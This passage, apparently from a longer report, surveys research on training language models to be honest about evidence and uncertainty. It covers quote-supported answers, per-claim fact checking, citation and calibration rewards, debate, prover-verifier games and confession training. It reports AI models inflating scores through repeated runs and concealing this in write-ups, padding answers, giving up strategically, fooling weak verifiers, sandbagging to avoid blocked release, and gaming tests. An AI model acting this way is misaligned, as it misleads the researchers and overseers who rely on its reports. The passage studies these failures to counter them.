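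The reviewers may have been harsher than usual because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a small sample, though a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The study shows a gap between research that looks competent and research that is sound, but because it tested finished products, it can't show that raters' preferences caused the gap.

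Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found less candid write-ups in a similar test. The group asked models to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training.

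| Model | What it achieved | What its write-up claimed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if judged generously | Left out the repeated runs that inflated its score |
| Fable 5 | No improvement | Claimed an improvement and mentioned the repeated runs only in passing |
| GPT-6 Astra (newer) | The highest score, based on partly rebuilding SDPO | Left out SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 (newer) | A score that owed little to its supposed innovation | Presented that innovation as its main contribution |

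The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol excludes gains from the repeated runs and adjusts for its method making training much slower. Repeated runs raise the best score because training involves chance. If identical runs differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, and a reader who saw only that score would mistake the difference for an improvement in the method.

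Working notes from GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Both models also described their methods at length while barely acknowledging the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye consider these descriptions misleading, though not directly untrue, which makes them close to paltering. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or inconsistent.

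This is the strongest evidence of dishonesty among the technical cases, because the notes show what the write-ups concealed. It is still weak evidence about preference-based training. The task set a score to beat, and a model could learn to pursue high scores from training on automatically scored problems. Exaggerating a method's novelty looks more like an attempt to impress a reader, but human researchers do it too, and models learn from their papers. Epoch AI tested only one invention and didn't compare models from different stages of training.

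The two studies may have reached different conclusions about honesty because they set different tasks. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy reviewers, and a well-documented failure was acceptable. Epoch AI asked for an improvement, so an honest report of failure would have meant failing the task. The models and instructions also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

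Newer models still fall short on ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

AI agents can do better when researchers have a good way to score the result. Anthropic had agents develop training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy, and the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The method also did well in a separate audit of the model's behaviour and on a model 4.5 times as large. Checks like these are harder to pass by rerunning an experiment until the score looks good.

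## Training methods that reward evidence and stated uncertainty

Developers can also build better checks into training. Correcting a single bias in a reward model, such as its penalty for hedges, doesn't help the judge tell whether the $412 million figure has any evidence behind it. Other methods give the judge more information: a quotation, search results, the right answer, an opponent's objections, or the model's own account of what it did. But a model may learn to cite or hedge wherever that earns reward rather than where the answer needs it, which would turn citations and hedges into new surface features.

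### A quotation for the rater

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that passed a question to Google Search, processed the pages it found and gave an answer with one quotation. The software forced it to copy quotations word for word, so it couldn't invent one. Raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and a reward model learned from about 33,000 of these comparisons.

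An answer can be plausible without being supported by its quoted evidence, and vice versa. Asked about the day the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, GopherCite gave an exact date in March 1977 but quoted lines that contain no date. Raters called this plausible but unsupported. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quoted page supported that claim, but the claim doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

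GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 50% of 115 factual questions before reinforcement learning and 61% afterwards. The best result, 80%, came from generating 64 answers with the version from before reinforcement learning and keeping the one with the highest reward score. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the best result was 67%. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions where its answer had the lowest reward score, about 90% of its remaining factual answers and 80% of its remaining explanations were plausible and supported.

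Support from a source doesn't make an answer true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the answer-with-quote format encourages such answers, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings, so there would be nothing to quote for a true answer. Answer A about compostable nets has the same difficulty. Probably no page states that a reliable estimate doesn't exist, while any sales brochure containing a number could support answer B.

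### Checking every claim

A single quotation can't support all thirty claims in a market analysis. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model list the checkable claims in each answer, search the web for each one and decide whether the results supported it. Checking one answer took two minutes with the existing software. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made the check fast enough to use during training.

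If the checker finds support for F of an answer's T claims, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · W.

The first term is roughly the share of claims with support, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. For the final comparison, GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers against the starting model's.

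| Reward used in training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% (by definition) |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

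When training rewarded support and detail without the comparison, the answers had the highest share of supported claims but were the least popular, because the model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

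The comparison term largely solved this, but it is an ordinary preference judgement by a model without sources. It could therefore bring back the surface features that checking each claim was meant to discourage. Its weight in these experiments was low, at 0.1. The researchers also did not have people check the final answers, because checking long answers by hand is expensive.

The first term alone can go wrong on the fishing-net question. Suppose the checker divides answer A into three claims. It finds support for the two published ranges but not for the statement that no reliable estimate exists, so A earns 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. It divides answer B into five claims and finds support for the three drivers but not for the market size or the growth rate, so B also earns 3 / (5 + 1) = 0.5. If the model then adds twenty well-documented facts about fishing gear to answer B, its reward rises to 23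 / (25 + 1) = 0.88, even though the answer still includes the $412 million figure.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others that train models to be more accurate. They didn't fully reproduce the published results of any of the five. When they applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B and ran the same tests on the resulting models, none was substantially better than the original model. This weakens the case for rewarding supported claims but doesn't refute it, because their test of the method with the reward described above used only a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted a small add-on instead of the whole model.

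Their results illustrate both ways of gaming the share of supported claims. FAITH, a method that trains on short quiz answers, had the highest share of all, but its biographies were a sentence or less and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12 in the starting model's. Padding was also common. The reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained such claims. But the rate was between 36% and 46% for all the methods that wrote long answers, so this short run doesn't show that the reward taught the model to pad.

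The checker is also less reliable when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A true claim with no matching search result counts as unsupported, so training with such a checker may discourage models from stating true things that few web pages mention.

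*Only Say What You Know* (2026) tests a simpler reward as one of its comparisons. The checker retrieves documents and decides only whether the answer contradicts them. Under this rule, an answer earns nothing extra for padding or for useful content. An invented figure for an obscure market would pass if none of the retrieved documents gave a different one.

### Paying for the form of a citation

Some developers train search agents, which look things up over many steps before they write, with a separate reward for citations. The idea goes back to WebGPT, a system from OpenAI that learned from people's preferences between answers with references, according to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026). In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the citation reward is

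0.6 × F₁ + 0.4 × format score,

where F₁ measures how well the citations match the claims. An answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing earns 0.4. An answer with an F₁ of 0.6 and a format score of zero earns 0.36.

Some reward for format is reasonable, because a program must find the citations before it can check them. But this part of the reward directly rewards a model for looking well sourced. The judge model's instructions also count a statement as fully supported when "most information in the statement" comes from the source, so a sentence with one invented number might pass.

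*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds its reward for well-cited reasoning only when the agent's final answer is right, so good citations can't compensate for a wrong answer. The method therefore needs questions with known answers, which rules out most forecasts and many market analyses.

### A price for misplaced confidence

None of these rewards depends on the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward gave one point for a right answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score, so a right answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earned −q².

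If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p².

Because p² rises with p, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the model averages 0.64 when it states 80% confidence and 0.60 when it claims certainty. At a 30% chance, the averages are 0.09 and −0.40, so claiming certainty lowers the score most when the answer is least likely to be right.

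The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both paragraphs, leaving the model without the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on the other six sets |
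|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Correctness and confidence, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The confidence term almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. The model in the third row wrote out a discussion of its own uncertainty, which would look careful to a reader, but the confidence it then stated was nearly as unreliable as before. The model in the last row did not write this discussion and was much better calibrated.

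The method works less well on questions unlike those used in training. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. A question about the market in 2030 would depend entirely on how well the method transfers to new kinds of questions, because no one can score the answer during training.

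### When giving up pays

The balance between the two parts of this reward matters. If a developer doubles the confidence penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model that writes "Unknown" and states a confidence of 0 gets exactly 0. It therefore earns more by giving up on every question that it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. With the confidence penalty alone and no reward for being right, an honest attempt earns −p(1 − p), so it never earns more than giving up.

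*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested whether models discover this. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards on a similar set of two-paragraph questions. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Reward used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
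| Correctness and confidence penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Confidence penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. We would expect this pattern if the model gave up on questions selectively. The researchers also saw models respond "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 near the end of training.

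The effect doesn't always occur. With the same double penalty, accuracy fell by less than half a point on one collection of mathematics problems but to almost zero on another. The study doesn't establish when training will lead a model to exploit the loophole.

A model that has learned to give up by answering "Unknown" has excellent calibration, because it states no confidence in answers that are indeed wrong. A developer who measured only calibration would be pleased with it. But "Unknown" leads the reader to think that the model has nothing to offer, when it might have had a 40% chance of giving the right answer. This is close to paltering, because the answer misleads the reader even though the stated confidence is accurate.

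Developers can avoid the loophole by choosing the reward carefully. The study proves that a whole family of rewards never pays for giving up, and shows that the family is closely related to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Take their score for a stated threshold t, weight it by 2(1 − t) and add it up over every threshold below the model's confidence c. A right answer then earns

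∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong one loses

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = c²,

which is exactly the reward that Damani's group used. A model trained this way is in effect taking the test at every threshold at once.

### Caveats that carry no information

Most users see doubt expressed in caveats, not numbers. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats and small disagreements almost by reflex. In Horn's example, Claude Opus 5.5 rejects a claim as literally stated but adds that "a weaker version of it is plausible and worth taking seriously". Horn finds that such language appears constantly, whether or not the claim is true, and suggests that reinforcement learning may have rewarded it or that it may come from efforts to avoid sycophancy.

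This is one user's impression, with one example and no counts, so it can't show what training did, but researchers could measure what the user describes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Hedged and unhedged answers are then both right 80% of the time, so readers can't use the hedges to judge which answers are more likely to be right. If the model instead hedges 5 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, its hedged answers are right 25% of the time and its unhedged ones about 94% of the time.

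A rater who likes to see doubt acknowledged but can't tell which answers are wrong would favour the uninformative hedging, because it puts a caveat on 50 answers instead of 20. The confidence rewards avoid this problem by comparing each stated confidence with whether the answer was correct. However, they train a number, and the wording around it may not change.

### An opponent who can quote the source

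Another approach helps the judge find the faults. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave language models a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. The judges never saw the story. In a debate, two copies of a model each argued for a different answer over three rounds. A program marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. In "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

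| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one that a judge-like model found most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a lone consultant, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent did. An ordinary chat is more like consultancy than debate, so this is some evidence that rewarding persuasion does harm partly because only one side speaks.

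The result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. When human judges made mistakes, it was usually because the debater on the correct side argued weakly, mostly by choosing poor quotations. The researchers selected arguments but didn't train a model on the debates. Their models had also already been through RLHF, which may have made them more inclined to be honest.

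Debate would suit some disputes about fishing-net sales. If one model cites the trade report for $412 million, its opponent can quote the note that this figure includes ropes, traps and lines. If neither side has data on future sales, an opponent can still point out that a forecast has no source. But debate can't determine the true figure, and a judge choosing between two numbers would again have to choose the one with the more plausible explanation.

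### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained language models to write answers that are easier to check. They began by rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right.

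The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It repeats these steps for several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a problem and one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and still convince the verifier.
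3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier learns to catch them.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, although the model had become considerably better at solving problems. It was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a gap that the researchers call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions had at first contained obvious blunders but came to contain single subtle mistakes. People appeared to find these harder to catch, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

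The researchers also trained a prover for plausibility alone by rewarding it only for convincing the verifier. The prover learned to convince small verifiers from the early rounds while its accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers from later rounds resisted for longer, and those from after the first round with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted throughout. A good verifier can therefore withstand some optimisation against it if its training includes enough attempts to fool it.

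This training requires problems with known answers, because the game depends on knowing which solutions are wrong. The verifier's size matters too. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and the verifier didn't become more robust when it had the same power as the prover. This experiment doesn't show whether the approach would work for a market analysis, where the flaw is more likely to be a missing fact than a bad step in the reasoning.

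### A separate reward for admitting faults

A model sometimes has information about its answer that no judge can see, such as a failed search or a rerun that inflated a score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model disclose this information. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI prompted it to write a "confession" that listed the explicit and implicit instructions for the task, assessed whether the answer had followed each one, and mentioned any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score had no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated could be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward for its answer.

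Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure may understate the problem, because the total includes cases where the model behaved well. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of those violations.

The confession judge can also be fooled, so a model might lie in both its answer and its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. The trick then earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge half the time,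 but the model can instead admit it and show exactly how it worked, which the judge can easily confirm. Admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it, as long as the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time.

One experiment that supports this trained a model to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that counted badly judged both the answers and the confessions. The model in training learned to put "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long, and the judge increasingly accepted them. Meanwhile, the model admitted more of its failures in its confessions, and eventually nearly all of them.

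A model trained to confess could learn to accuse itself of everything by reflex, but the follow-up results from Barak and colleagues are fairly reassuring. Training changed the model's confessions little when it had behaved well, and most of those confessions correctly reported no fault. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

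Results got worse on one test, which checks whether a model deliberately underperforms after learning that a score above 50% will prevent its release. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the reason. All these results come from experimental models, so they don't show how often OpenAI's released models make unsupported claims or hide them.

The method is weakest at exposing plausible errors that the model hasn't recognised. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. If a model made up the $412 million figure and internally represents it as made up, a confession could reveal that. If it applied the growth rate for nets to sales of all fishing gear without detecting the mismatch, it would honestly report that it had followed its instructions and cited its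 source.
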